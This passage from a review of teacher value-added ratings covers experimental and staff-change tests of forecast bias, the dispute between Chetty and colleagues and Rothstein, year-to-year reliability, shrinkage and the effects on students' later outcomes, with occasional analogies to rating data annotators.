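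The second experiment was much larger. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, rated teachers in six school districts in 2009–10 and randomly assigned classes to them in 2010–11. Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) report results for 1,181 teachers in grades 4 to 8 in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* Their main rating combined value-added, observers' scores for four videotaped lessons, and a student survey. They weighted each part by how well it predicted the teacher's value-added in a different year, and value-added got the most weight. They also dropped the top 1 percent of value-added ratings, because extreme gains can indicate cheating.

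Many schools did not follow the assignments. The share of students who stayed with their assigned teacher all year ranged from 66 percent in Dallas to 27 percent in Memphis. Comparing students by the teacher they ended up with would have brought back the sorting, because families and principals influenced the changes. Kane and colleagues instead used a method called instrumental variables, which uses only the random part of the variation. They estimated how much the assigned teacher's rating affected students' scores, then divided that by how much it affected the rating of the teacher the students actually had.

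In an invented example, students assigned to a teacher rated 0.10 higher end up, after all the changes, with teachers rated 0.03 higher on average. If their scores are also 0.03 higher, the slope of scores on their actual teachers' ratings is 0.03/0.03, or 1. The real dilution was about as strong, since a one-unit difference in rating between assigned teachers became a difference of 0.29 between actual teachers.

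| Experiment | Rating | Subject | Slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Value-added | Math | 0.85 | 0.51 to 1.20 |
| Los Angeles | Value-added | English | 0.99 | 0.44 to 1.53 |
| Measures of Effective Teaching | Composite | Math | 1.04 | 0.77 to 1.31 |
| Measures of Effective Teaching | Composite | English | 0.70 | 0.28 to 1.11 |
| Measures of Effective Teaching | Value-added only | Both | 1.15 | 0.86 to 1.44 |

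Every interval includes 1 and excludes zero, so the ratings contained information about teachers and may have had no forecast bias. But the intervals are wide, and for English, neither experiment can rule out that half of the predicted differences were spurious. The math results are stronger, especially in the larger experiment, where a forecast bias of more than about 23 percent is unlikely.

Without shrinkage, the value-added ratings in the second experiment had a slope of 0.43. A district that publishes unshrunk ratings, as many do, would therefore lead principals to expect differences between teachers more than twice as large as those that appear with the next class. This exaggeration doesn't change the teachers' order if all the ratings come from the same test and are equally noisy, but it can when a district pools math and English teachers, because English ratings are noisier.

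### What the lotteries left out

Principals decided which teachers could take part. In Los Angeles, they had to consider the two teachers interchangeable for the two class lists, and in the larger experiment, they had to consider every teacher in a group capable of teaching any of the group's classes. A teacher who gets the most disruptive children every year because nobody else can manage them would probably not qualify. In Denver, some groups mixed teachers who were certified to teach Spanish-speaking students with teachers who were not. Those schools could not follow the lottery without giving some children a teacher who didn't speak their language. Across the city, the rating of the teacher students were assigned had no detectable effect on the rating of the teacher they actually got.

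The teachers in the lottery were somewhat less exposed to sorting than their colleagues. Kane and colleagues measured how much teachers within a school differed, year after year, in their classes' average earlier scores. The standard deviation was about 0.30 for teachers in the lottery and 0.44 for other teachers in the same schools. A spread of 0.30 is still substantial, so the experiment did test ratings estimated under sorting. But it did not cover the teachers with the most unusual assignments, who are most at risk from biased ratings.

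Both experiments also moved students only between classrooms in the same school. Districts compare teachers across schools too, and families' reasons for choosing a school differ from principals' reasons for assigning students to classes. Kane and colleagues write that their evidence does not inform comparisons across schools.

Even within a school, a slope of 1 shows only that ratings predict results correctly on average. Kane and Staiger estimated that their ratings captured only about 53 percent of the real variation between math teachers. In the larger experiment, many classes whose teachers were rated in the bottom tenth made large gains. Much of this error is noise, which more years of data would reduce. But the slope can be 1 even if every teacher's rating has a lasting bias, as an invented example shows.

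| | True effect | Lasting bias | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Teacher B | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Teacher C | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Teacher D | −3 | +1 | −2 |

The two teachers rated +2 have an average true effect of +2, and the two rated −2 have an average of −2. The slope is exactly 1, yet every rating is off by a point, and A has the same rating as B, and C the same as D. This could happen if a principal regularly gave the stronger teacher of each pair students who were harder to teach in ways the records don't show.

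Chetty and colleagues call this error teacher-level bias and distinguish it from forecast bias. They consider it unlikely that a model with no forecast bias would have much teacher-level bias, because the slope would then be exactly 1 only if the biases and the true effects offset each other perfectly, as they do in the example. This is a good argument against a perfect offset but a weaker one against a partial offset, since no experiment has measured the slope precisely enough to tell 1 from 0.9.

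Sorting can also bias ratings that do not use test scores. A well-prepared class may make a lesson look better to an observer, and cheerful students may give higher marks in a survey. In *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality*, Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues randomly assigned classes to 66 math teachers in four districts to test value-added, observations and surveys, and combined their results with those of two earlier experiments. In the Measures of Effective Teaching data, ratings based only on observations predicted test scores with a slope of 0.81, and those based only on surveys with a slope of 0.94. The standard errors were about 0.3, twice those for value-added, so these results rule out little.

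The slope is near 1 for test scores, but not for every other outcome. In *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors*, Blazar (2018) found that teachers' estimated effects on attitudes and behaviors did predict results after random assignment, but some of the estimates were badly biased. Blazar recommends using them for low-stakes decisions, such as choosing training for a teacher, rather than for decisions about jobs.

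### Staff changes in New York City

Experiments are expensive, and principals can refuse to take part. Chetty and colleagues instead used ordinary teacher turnover. Their records covered about 2.5 million students in grades 3 to 8 in one district between 1989 and 2009. They do not name the district, but others have identified it as New York City. In a typical year, 30 percent of teachers moved to a different grade in the same school, 6 percent moved to another school in the district and 6 percent left.

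Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and one of the teachers leaves. The replacement's rating is 0.3 higher. If the ratings have no forecast bias and the new fourth graders resemble the previous ones, the grade's average score should rise by 0.3/3, or 0.1. This calculation uses only the grade average, so it is unaffected by the kind of sorting of children between classrooms that Rothstein's falsification tests had detected.

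For school $s$, grade $g$ and year $t$, the regression is

$$\Delta \bar{Y}_{sgt} = a + \lambda\,\Delta Q_{sgt} + \Delta\chi_{sgt}$$

where $\Delta \bar{Y}$ is the change in the grade's average score from one year to the next, $\Delta Q$ is the change in the average rating of its teachers, and $\Delta\chi$ is the change in everything else that affects scores. Chetty and colleagues estimated the ratings without data from either of the two years. Otherwise a lucky class would have raised both its teacher's rating and the score that the rating was supposed to predict.

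The slope was 0.974, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.91 to 1.04, so the estimated forecast bias was 2.6 percent. That is not significantly different from zero, and a bias above 9.1 percent is unlikely. This estimate is far more precise than those from either experiment. Because some of the teachers changed schools, it also offers some evidence on comparisons between schools, which the lotteries could not test.

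The precision depends on the assumption that staff changes are unrelated to changes in the students, which a lottery would not need. Chetty and colleagues argue that few families would move to another neighborhood because one teacher had left, and that most departures have causes such as parental leave or a spouse's new job. They also found that when a teacher in the top 5 percent of new arrivals joined a grade, average scores immediately rose by 0.042 standard deviations. The same students' scores from the year before, which the new teacher could not have affected, were only 0.008 higher than those of the previous cohort. Growth therefore increased by about 0.035, close to the 0.042 that the ratings predicted.

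As a separate check, Chetty and colleagues matched about 90 percent of the school data to federal tax returns, which contain facts about families that no school district has. They used household income, marital status, home ownership, retirement saving and the mother's age at the child's birth to predict the part of each student's score that the value-added model did not explain. If teachers were rated highly because their students came from better-off families, these predictions would be higher for those students.

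A one-unit difference in teachers' ratings went with a difference of only 0.002 in the scores predicted from family background, a forecast bias of 0.2 percent. The bias could have been as large as about 15 percent if the predictions had been perfectly correlated with the ratings. The family data also supported the staff-change design, because the scores predicted from family background alone hardly moved when the average rating of a grade's teachers changed.

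But the tax data only cover what a tax return can measure. A child's motivation or a parent's skill at lobbying the principal could still cause bias. Only the staff-change test can detect bias from such hidden traits, so the argument over New York focused on whether the test's central assumption holds.

### The dispute over missing teachers and earlier scores

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Rothstein (2017) repeated the staff-change analysis with North Carolina data and initially found a nearly identical slope of 1.03, with a standard error of 0.02. He then replaced the students' current scores with their scores from the previous year. This slope should have been zero if staff changes were unrelated to the students, but it was 0.144. Grades that gained better-rated teachers were also getting students who had already been doing better, so some of the credit for the high scores may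 have belonged to the students rather than the teachers.

To correct for this, Rothstein used the change in students' growth instead of the change in their final scores. The slope fell to 0.889, with a standard error of 0.015. No other adjustment for the students' preparation gave a slope above 0.93.

Rothstein attributes most of the problem to missing data, and less to good teachers seeking out improving schools. A teacher who appears in the records only in the two years being compared has no rating from other years, and Chetty and colleagues' main analysis left out these teachers' classrooms. But if a grade has four classes and one is left out, the average for the other three depends on how the principal distributed the students, so sorting between classrooms affects the comparison again. When Rothstein included every classroom and gave unrated teachers an expected rating, usually the average,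 the slope was 0.904 even without adjusting for students' preparation. His preferred estimates are around 0.85, a forecast bias of about 15 percent.

Chetty and colleagues had already tried something similar in New York, where about 16 percent of the observations lacked a teacher rating. When they filled the gaps with the average rating, their slope also fell, to 0.877. They attribute the drop to the way they filled the gaps. If an excellent teacher stays in the district for only one year and is given an average rating, scores rise with no matching rise in the recorded ratings, and errors like this pull the slope down. As evidence, they show that the slope recovered as the share of filled-in ratings fell.

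| New York City sample | Slope |
|---|---|
| Only classrooms with rated teachers | 0.974 |
| All classrooms, with the average filled in for unrated teachers | 0.877 |
| Only grades in which less than 25 percent of ratings are missing | 0.952 |
| Only grades in which no ratings are missing | 0.990 |

The last row is the best evidence on their side. It leaves out whole grades instead of single classrooms, so sorting within a grade cannot affect it, and it doesn't fill in missing ratings with guesses. But grades in which every teacher has a rating from other years probably have unusually stable staffs, and the ratings might work better there than elsewhere. Rothstein notes that dropping classrooms and filling in ratings both depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

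Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied that the link to students' earlier scores is an artifact of using the same tests twice. When 1994 is compared with 1995, the ratings leave out both years but still include 1993, when the fourth graders of 1994 took their third-grade tests. Anything that affected scores across the whole school in 1993 can therefore show up in both the teachers' ratings and the students' earlier scores, even if staff changes were random. They conclude that Rothstein's check would reject valid research designs.

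Rothstein replies that the link also appears without earlier tests. When he predicted students' scores only from characteristics such as race and free-lunch status, the predictions still moved with the staff's ratings in North Carolina, which overlapping test data cannot explain. In New York, the corresponding check with parents' tax records found almost no movement. Each side's position is therefore better supported in its own data, and the mix of students may have changed more with the staff's ratings in North Carolina than in New York.

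In *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014) repeated the staff-change test on a third set of data, from Los Angeles, and concluded that value-added ratings had little or no forecast bias. Unlike Rothstein's results, theirs did not depend on how they handled missing ratings. They also found the same link between staff changes and students' earlier scores, and they agree with Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff that it is mechanical.

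The remaining disagreement is between a slope close to 1 and one of about 0.85. It may look minor, but it has different implications for a district's average forecasts and for individual teachers. Suppose that with unlimited data a teacher's rating would settle at the true effect $\gamma$ plus a lasting bias $b$. The slope is then

$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{var}(\gamma) + \operatorname{cov}(\gamma, b)}{\operatorname{var}(\gamma) + \operatorname{var}(b) + 2\operatorname{cov}(\gamma, b)}$$

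If the bias is unrelated to true effectiveness, the covariance is zero, and the variance of the bias is $1/\lambda - 1$ times the variance of the true effects. This is about 3 percent for a slope of 0.974 and about 18 percent for a slope of 0.85. Taking the square root to compare standard deviations, a slope of 0.85 means the typical bias would be about 42 percent as large as the typical difference between a teacher and the average.

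The covariance between bias and true effectiveness may not be zero. Rothstein cites Horváth's estimate that their correlation is −0.3, meaning that better teachers tend to get students who make them look worse. In that case the variance of the bias would be nearly 35 percent of the variance of the true effects. Rothstein estimates that around 25 percent of teachers would then be misclassified, even in a best case. A district could therefore accept a 15 percent forecast bias when predicting the average benefit of a hiring policy and still have good reason not to dismiss a particular teacher over a rating.

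### Why earlier scores matter so much

Both sides agree that ratings would be far worse if they didn't adjust for students' earlier scores. Chetty and colleagues reran the staff-change test on models with fewer and fewer adjustments.

| What the model adjusts for, besides grade and year | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Earlier scores, student characteristics, and class and school averages | 2.6% |
| Earlier scores, including class and school averages | 3.8% |
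| The student's own earlier scores in math and English | 4.8% |
| The student's own earlier score in the same subject | 10.2% |
| Everything in the full model except earlier scores | 45.4% |
| Nothing | 66% |

Controlling for race, language, poverty, special education and attendance together improved the ratings less than controlling for a single earlier test score. One likely reason is that principals form classes largely by past performance, which the model can include. Adding a score from a second subject also helped, which suggests that one score is too noisy to be enough on its own.

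The Measures of Effective Teaching experiment supports this with a different test. Kane and colleagues checked whether the part of each rating that an adjustment had removed predicted scores after random assignment. If it did, the adjustment had removed some of the teachers' real effect. The part removed by adjusting for students' earlier scores had a slope of only 0.05, so almost none of it was due to teaching. The part removed by adjusting for the average characteristics of classmates had a slope of 1.15, so within a school, that adjustment penalized good teachers for having strong classes. The result for student demographics was too imprecise to settle whether models should include them.

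An annotation company that knows only the task type and language of its items, and has no record of how hard or disputed they are, is closer to the fifth row of the table than the first. The size of the bias would depend on how the company assigns work.

The low bias among teachers also depends on how schools match students with teachers. Kane and Staiger found heavy sorting by past achievement in Los Angeles, New York and Boston. The expected scores of different teachers' classes had a standard deviation of about 0.5, but the correlation between teachers' effectiveness and their students' expected scores was only 0.04 to 0.12. Strong students were in class together, but they were not much more likely to have a strong teacher. Parents mostly sort by choosing a school, but in New York 85 percent of the variation in teachers' value-added was within schools. An extra $10,000 of family income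 there was associated with a teacher rated less than 0.001 standard deviations higher.

Ratings could be more biased under other assignment systems. Koedel and colleagues point out that the evidence on bias comes almost entirely from math and reading in grades 4 to 8, where students take a test every year, and that high schools probably sort students more strictly. The Measures of Effective Teaching experiment included some ninth-grade classes, but more than half of the students had no final score. The slope for ninth-grade math was 0.58 with a standard error of 0.66, which is compatible with both perfectly calibrated ratings and worthless ones.

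Koedel and colleagues also discuss a survey in which Arizona elementary principals said they consider parents' wishes and how a child gets along with particular teachers and classmates when assigning students to classes. These factors, which value-added models do not measure directly, cause lasting bias in a teacher's rating only if students' earlier scores do not reflect them and the teacher keeps getting the same kind of student. For example, a teacher with a reputation for handling hyperactive children might keep getting them.

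## Repeated measurement: how much ratings change from year to year

A district whose ratings are nearly unbiased still has to decide how much weight to give one year's result. If the same teachers get very different ratings the next year, a single year's rating is weak evidence for granting or denying tenure.

McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, followed elementary and middle school math teachers in five large Florida districts over five school years. They treat the rating of teacher $j$ in year $t$ as the sum of three parts:

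$$\hat{\gamma}_{jt} = u_j + v_{jt} + e_{jt}$$

The part $u_j$ is the same every year and includes any lasting bias as well as skill. The part $v_{jt}$ covers anything that affects the whole class in one year only, such as the teacher's illness or good chemistry among the students. The part $e_{jt}$ is the luck of individual students.

An analyst with one year of data can estimate the typical size of $e_{jt}$ from how widely students' results vary within a class. But a real, temporary change in teaching looks the same as luck that affects the whole class. Koedel and colleagues give the example of a class with unusually large gains. The teacher may have bonded with these students, or bad luck on last year's test may have lowered their starting scores. With more years of data, analysts can see that the gains did not last, but not which explanation was right. To tell the two apart, they would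 need something like several tests of the same material on different days.

Only the lasting part of a rating carries over from one year to the next. If the other parts are independent across years, the correlation between two years' ratings equals their reliability, which is the share of the variation that lasts. The split below averages the Florida results over the five districts.

| Model | Schools | Lasting | Whole class, one year only | Luck of individual students |
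|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for the earlier score | Elementary | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Controls for the earlier score | Middle | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Score gains | Elementary | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| Score gains | Middle | 35% | 24% | 40% |
| Score gains with student fixed effects | Elementary | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Score gains with student fixed effects | Middle | 28% | 10% | 61% |

Middle school ratings are steadier partly because most of these teachers have several classes and so more students. The one-year class effects remain mostly unexplained. Changes in teachers' experience, degrees and training accounted for less than 1 percent of them in elementary schools and 2 to 7 percent in middle schools.

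### Why the published correlations differ

Across the studies that Koedel and colleagues reviewed, the correlation between one year's ratings and the next ranged from 0.18 to 0.64. Much of that range comes from the choice of model. In three studies that controlled for earlier scores but did not use school or student fixed effects, the correlations were between 0.47 and 0.64. When researchers added school fixed effects, which limit the comparison to teachers in the same school, the correlations were between 0.18 and 0.33. With student fixed effects, the Florida average was 0.29. Fixed effects leave less information for telling teachers apart, so chance accounts for more of the remaining differences in their ratings.

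McCaffrey and colleagues summarize results from San Diego that show the same pattern within a single city. Without fixed effects, 43 percent of teachers in the bottom fifth and 50 percent of those in the top fifth stayed in the same fifth the next year. With student and school fixed effects, the figures fell to 30 and 35 percent.

Ratings based on few students are also imprecise. In Florida, standard errors for teachers with fewer than five students averaged 0.46 to 0.92 standard deviations of student scores, depending on the model and grade level. Errors that large can put an ordinary teacher at either end of the ranking, so the researchers excluded teachers with fewer than 15 students before calculating the correlations.

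A higher correlation between years doesn't always mean a better model, because lasting bias also makes ratings stable. McCaffrey and colleagues suspect this problem in their most stable model, which controlled for one earlier score. Teachers' true effects don't depend on the choice of model, yet this one produced larger estimates of the lasting differences between teachers than the others did. They conclude that one score doesn't fully adjust for differences between students, and that some teachers get credit year after year for being assigned strong classes. The gap between the models could also have come from errors in the gain-score model, which can penalize good teachers who regularly get high-scoring students. In the Los Angeles experiment, gain scores did not predict results better than ratings that controlled for earlier scores.

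### Moving between the top and the bottom

If ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, the correlation between one year's ratings and the next determines how many teachers change groups. The table shows where teachers in the bottom fifth would be a year later.

| Year-to-year correlation | Bottom fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
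| 0.3 | 32% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 26% | 12% | 5% | 1% |

The actual movements in Florida, calculated with student fixed effects, were close to the row for 0.3. Between 30 and 41 percent of elementary teachers in the bottom fifth were there again the next year, depending on the district, and 10 to 16 percent had moved to the top fifth. If a district gave bonuses to the top fifth, about two-thirds of the recipients would change every year.

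*Is it Just a Bad Class?* (Goldhaber and Hansen, 2013) examined how much of a teacher's performance is permanent, using records of fifth-grade teachers in North Carolina. An earlier version of the study had found year-to-year correlations of about 0.5 in math and 0.3 in reading. Ratings changed substantially over time even for teachers with many students. The study also found a component of performance that was stable over long periods, so choosing teachers by their ratings could raise achievement, but this stable component was considerably smaller than analysts had assumed.

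### Shrinking a noisy rating

Shrinkage allows for this instability by replacing a teacher's raw rating with a weighted average of the raw rating $\hat{\gamma}_j$ and the average for all teachers, $\bar{\gamma}$:

$$\hat{\gamma}_j^{*} = a_j\,\hat{\gamma}_j + (1 - a_j)\,\bar{\gamma}$$

The weight $a_j$ is the reliability of that teacher's rating. For a teacher with $T_j$ years of data and $n_j$ students a year, it is

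$$a_j = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + (\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_j)/T_j}$$

This formula extends the one that removed the false teacher effects on height, so that it covers several years of data. The variances are those of the three parts, with $\sigma_e^2$ measured per student.

In an invented example, the variance is 0.0225 for the lasting part, 0.01 for the one-year class effects and 0.36 for individual students. The average teacher has a rating of zero.

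| | Students a year | Years | Raw rating | Weight | Shrunken rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 20 | 1 | +0.30 | 0.45 | +0.13 |
| Teacher B | 20 | 3 | +0.30 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| Teacher C | 5 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.22 | +0.09 |

C has the highest raw rating but the lowest shrunken one, because it is based on only five students, and luck can easily move an average of five that far. If C is excellent, the shrunken rating is unfairly low until more data arrive. Koedel and colleagues cite two studies in which shrinkage did little to improve accuracy. One reason might be that when teachers have similar amounts of data, shrinkage moves all their ratings toward the average by about the same proportion, which barely changes their order.

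Averaging more years reduces the noise itself. If one year's ratings have a reliability of $r$, the average of $T$ years has a reliability of

$$r_T = \frac{Tr}{1 + (T-1)r}$$

Across the Florida models, average reliability for elementary teachers was about 0.29 with one year of data, 0.45 with two and 0.55 with three. For middle school teachers, it was 0.39, 0.56 and 0.66. A company can use a similar calculation, with labeled items in place of years, to estimate how much of an annotator's work to check before rating them.

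The formula assumes that a teacher's underlying skill never changes. In practice, performance drifts, so older results become less relevant. Koedel and colleagues report that Goldhaber and Hansen found little practical benefit from using more than three years of data to predict future performance.

### Wrong decisions about teachers

Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, simulated how often a district would misjudge upper elementary teachers if it used a statistical test to compare each one with the district average. The district could flag a teacher who is really average, or miss one who is really much better or worse. Each error rate was about 35 percent with one year of data and about 25 percent with three. The overall rates, which cover all teachers who could be misclassified, were lower, at 20 and 10 percent,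 partly because many teachers are far enough from the cutoff that noise rarely puts them on the wrong side.

Glazerman, Loeb and colleagues (2010) point out in *Evaluating Teachers* that a stricter standard for tenure causes more good teachers to lose their jobs, while a looser one leaves more students with poor teachers. They think the debate has focused too much on the harm to teachers, and that a system that wrongly rejects a fairly large number of good teachers could still be better for students. They concede that this depends on having enough applicants to replace the teachers who leave.

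### One year and a whole career

Staiger and Kane (2014), in *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures*, argue that critics of value-added are using the wrong correlation. A year-to-year correlation compares one noisy rating with another. A principal deciding whether to keep a teacher needs to know how well this year's rating predicts the rest of the teacher's career, over which good and bad years partly cancel. If a rating is a lasting effect plus independent noise, its correlation with the lasting effect is the square root of the year-to-year correlation:

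$$\operatorname{corr}(\hat{\gamma}_{jt}, u_j) = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_{\hat{\gamma}}} = \sqrt{r}$$

A year-to-year correlation of 0.36 therefore implies a career correlation of 0.6. Staiger and Kane checked this in three large districts, using teachers in grades 4 to 8 who had six to nine years of ratings.

| Subject and district | Year to year | Predicted career correlation | Actual career correlation |
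|---|---|---|---|
| Math, District 1 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Math, District 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Math, District 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| English, District 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| English, District 2 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| English, District 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The predictions are close, partly because two errors offset each other. The career average includes the year used to predict it, which raises the correlation. For math in District 1, where teachers had 7.2 years of data on average, a fixed lasting effect plus independent noise would give a correlation of about 0.71. The actual correlation was 0.65, which suggests that teachers' performance drifted and lowered it. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit within a few years. And a career correlation cannot be used to detect lasting bias, because such bias affects both the single year and the career average.

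Still, one year of ratings predicts more than the movement between groups suggests. When District 1's math teachers were sorted into quarters by one year's ratings, the gap in career averages between the top and bottom quarters was 65 percent as large as when they were sorted by the career averages themselves. Kane's *Climate change and value added*, published by Brookings, reports that 55 to 65 percent of teachers in the bottom quarter in a single year were also there over their careers, and 82 to 87 percent were in the bottom half. The other 13 to 18 percent were above average over their careers, so dismissing teachers for one year in the bottom quarter would remove many by mistake.

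Staiger and Kane respond that every decision to keep a teacher is also a decision not to hire someone else. In their data, teachers in the bottom quarter after one year went on to do worse, on average, than a different beginner hired each year would have. If a district dismissed only teachers it was 95 percent sure were below average, it would keep some with up to a 90 percent chance of doing worse than those beginners. Staiger and Kane therefore favor identifying at least the bottom quarter as ineffective.

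The size of the benefit is less clear. McCaffrey and colleagues estimated that keeping only the top 60 percent of teachers would raise average effectiveness by about 0.04 standard deviations of student scores, even if the district knew every teacher's lasting effect exactly. With noisy ratings, the district would get only a fraction $\sqrt{r}$ of that gain, which equals Staiger and Kane's career correlation. With one year of data, it would lose about 47 percent of the gain in elementary schools and 38 percent in middle schools. By this estimate, the policy's main weakness is that even exact ratings would produce only a small gain.

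### Stability in other occupations

Other employers also act on unstable measures. McCaffrey and colleagues collected correlations from studies of several occupations.

| Occupation | Measure | Time between measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing-machine operators | Piece-rate earnings | 1 week | 0.92 |
| Sewing-machine operators | Piece-rate earnings | 23 weeks | 0.55 |
| Insurance salespeople | Value of policies sold | Month | 0.22 to 0.63 |
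| University faculty | Student ratings | Semester | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Baseball hitters | Batting average | Year | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| Baseball pitchers | Earned run average | Year | 0.12 to 0.45 |

Glazerman and colleagues add that the correlation between SAT scores and first-year college grades is only about 0.35. Selective colleges use the scores anyway, because the scores help them admit students who will do better on average.

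These comparisons show that teachers' ratings are not unusually unstable, but not that they are stable enough to justify dismissals. Occupations differ in how much harm a mistake does and in how closely the measure matches what the employer wants. An insurer wants the sales it counts, but a test measures only part of the learning a school wants. The sewing-machine operators may be the closest match for annotators who repeat one kind of task. The operators' output hardly changed from one week to the next but changed a lot over half a year, so a company that checks ratings over a few weeks could easily overestimate how long they stay accurate.

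### Which questions are on the test

Year-to-year correlations can miss error from the test itself. A math test contains only a small selection of the possible questions. *Item-Level Heterogeneity in Value Added Models* (2025) applies generalizability theory, which divides the variation in a measurement among its sources, and shows that estimated teacher effects depend on which items are selected. A teacher who is especially good at teaching fractions will get a higher rating if the test has many questions about fractions.

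In a simple version of the theory, a teacher's effect varies from item to item with variance $\sigma_q^2$, and a test has $k$ items drawn at random. The choice of items then adds $\sigma_q^2/k$ to the variance of the rating. Testing more students does not reduce this error, because they all answer the same questions. If next year's test emphasizes the same topics, the error recurs and looks like lasting skill. A company that rates annotators on one small, fixed set of test questions has the same problem.

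Comparisons between tests suggest that a teacher's rating can depend heavily on which test is used. Koedel and colleagues describe a study in which teachers' ratings on the procedures and problem-solving parts of the same math test had a correlation of about 0.30. Papay found a correlation of 0.55 in a larger sample with shrunken ratings, and attributed most of the disagreement to measurement error, not to what the tests covered. In Houston, ratings from two different tests had correlations of 0.59 in math and 0.50 in reading. The time of year also matters. AERA's *Trending Topic Research File* summarizes a 2020 study by Atteberry and Mangan that found low correlations between ratings based on fall scores and those based on spring scores.

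### Individual decisions and research averages

Noise that makes one teacher's rating nearly useless can be harmless in research. In the invented shrinkage example, the noise in a rating from one class of 20 has a standard deviation of about 0.17, slightly more than the 0.15 spread of lasting differences between teachers. If a researcher averages the ratings of 400 teachers from the same training program, and their errors are independent, the noise in the average is 0.17 divided by the square root of 400, or less than 0.01. Researchers can also estimate the noise and correct for it. But averaging doesn't help a teacher who loses a job because of an unlucky year, and it doesn't remove shared errors, such as those from a test that favors the program's curriculum.

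Specialists make a similar distinction. Pivovarova, Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger, in *Kappan* (2016), surveyed 67 authors of journal articles on value-added, and 33 replied. Respondents supported using the models for large-scale research and evaluation. Most could imagine attaching serious consequences to the ratings under certain conditions, such as alongside other evidence, but only two thought this was possible at the time. Half did not reply, so the survey may not represent the field.

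But schools cannot avoid decisions about individuals by waiting for better data, because automatically renewing a contract is also a personnel decision (Goldhaber and Loeb, 2013). A principal who ignores a noisy rating has to rely on something else, and Glazerman and colleagues argue that leaving value-added out usually makes these decisions less reliable. When they wrote, many districts rated more than 99 percent of their teachers satisfactory, which gave principals almost no information about whom to keep.

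## Later outcomes: does the yearly score track lasting benefit?

Even a rating free of bias and noise measures only a teacher's effect on the spring test score. It may be a poor guide to the teacher's effect on the outcomes we want, such as whether students remember the material, finish school and find good work.

### Fade-out of test gains

Students who had a good teacher lose much of their lead on later tests, a pattern economists call fade-out. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) found that in New York City a teacher's effect on scores shrank to about 25 percent of its original size after three or four years and then seemed to level off. The math effects that Kane and Staiger measured faded faster, with about half left after one year and none after two.

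Fade-out doesn't change the ranking of teachers if every teacher's effect shrinks by the same proportion. In an invented example, Teacher A raises scores by 10 points and Teacher B by 5.

| | Gain this spring | Gain left later, if both keep 25% | Gain left later, if A keeps 10% and B keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Teacher B | 5 | 1.25 | 3 |

The North Carolina data look more like the last column. Rothstein found in 2008 that a teacher's effect in the year of teaching correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the same teacher's cumulative effect over two years, so the one-year effect accounted for 9 to 25 percent of the variation in the two-year effect. These estimates come from the kinds of models that failed his falsification tests, so some of the effects that disappeared may never have been real.

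### College and earnings in New York

Test scores two years later are still test scores. To study adult outcomes, Chetty and colleagues used school and tax records for about 1.1 million former students and estimated

$$Y_i = a + \kappa\,\hat{m}_j + \eta_i$$

where $Y_i$ is an outcome such as earnings, adjusted for the earlier scores and other characteristics of the student's class. The teacher's rating $\hat{m}_j$ is in standard deviations of teachers' true effects on scores. It comes only from the teacher's classes in other years. The slope $\kappa$ is the gain from having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year.

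| Outcome | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| In college at age 20 | +0.82 percentage points | +2.2% |
| At a college whose former students earn more than the median | +0.72 percentage points | +5.4% |
| Birth as a teenager (women) | −0.61 percentage points | −4.6% |
| Contributing to a workplace retirement account at 28 | +0.55 percentage points | +2.8% |
| Earnings at 28 | +$350 a year | +1.65% |

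The effect on earnings fell to 1.34 percent when Chetty and colleagues also adjusted for parents' characteristics. If that effect lasted a whole career, each student would earn about $39,000 more, worth about $7,000 at age 12 after discounting. These figures exclude the top-rated 1 percent of teachers, whose results showed signs of cheating. Including them lowers the estimated long-term effects by 10 to 30 percent.

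Highly rated teachers can appear to lower or raise their students' earnings, depending on the age at which researchers measure those earnings. In their early twenties, students of these teachers earned less than other students because more of them were in college. The effect became positive at age 23 and grew through age 28.

The comparison between classrooms is valid only if ratings are unrelated to unrecorded student traits that affect adult outcomes, which Chetty and colleagues call a very strong assumption. They therefore repeated the analysis with their staff-change method. The effect on college attendance was 0.86 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.23, almost the same as in the classroom comparison. The earnings estimate was too imprecise to be useful, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of $581 to a gain of $665, so the earnings result depends on the classroom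 comparison.

### The dispute over controls

Rothstein repeated the long-run analysis in North Carolina with outcomes from high school records. He found positive effects with the New York method, but they shrank when he added controls.

The disagreement is about students whose teachers regularly get well-prepared classes. Chetty and colleagues estimate the effect of preparation by comparing different classes taught by the same teacher, subtract that effect from each student's outcome, and then compare teachers without further controls. After this adjustment, the students of teachers who get well-prepared classes still do better than expected. Rothstein suspects that these students have other advantages missing from the data. But ambitious families may also seek out teachers who do lasting good, in which case adding controls would remove part of the teachers' real effect.

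The table gives the effect of a teacher one standard deviation better, in percentage points.

| North Carolina outcome | Classrooms, New York method | Classrooms, added controls | Staff changes | Staff changes, controlling for earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated from high school | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
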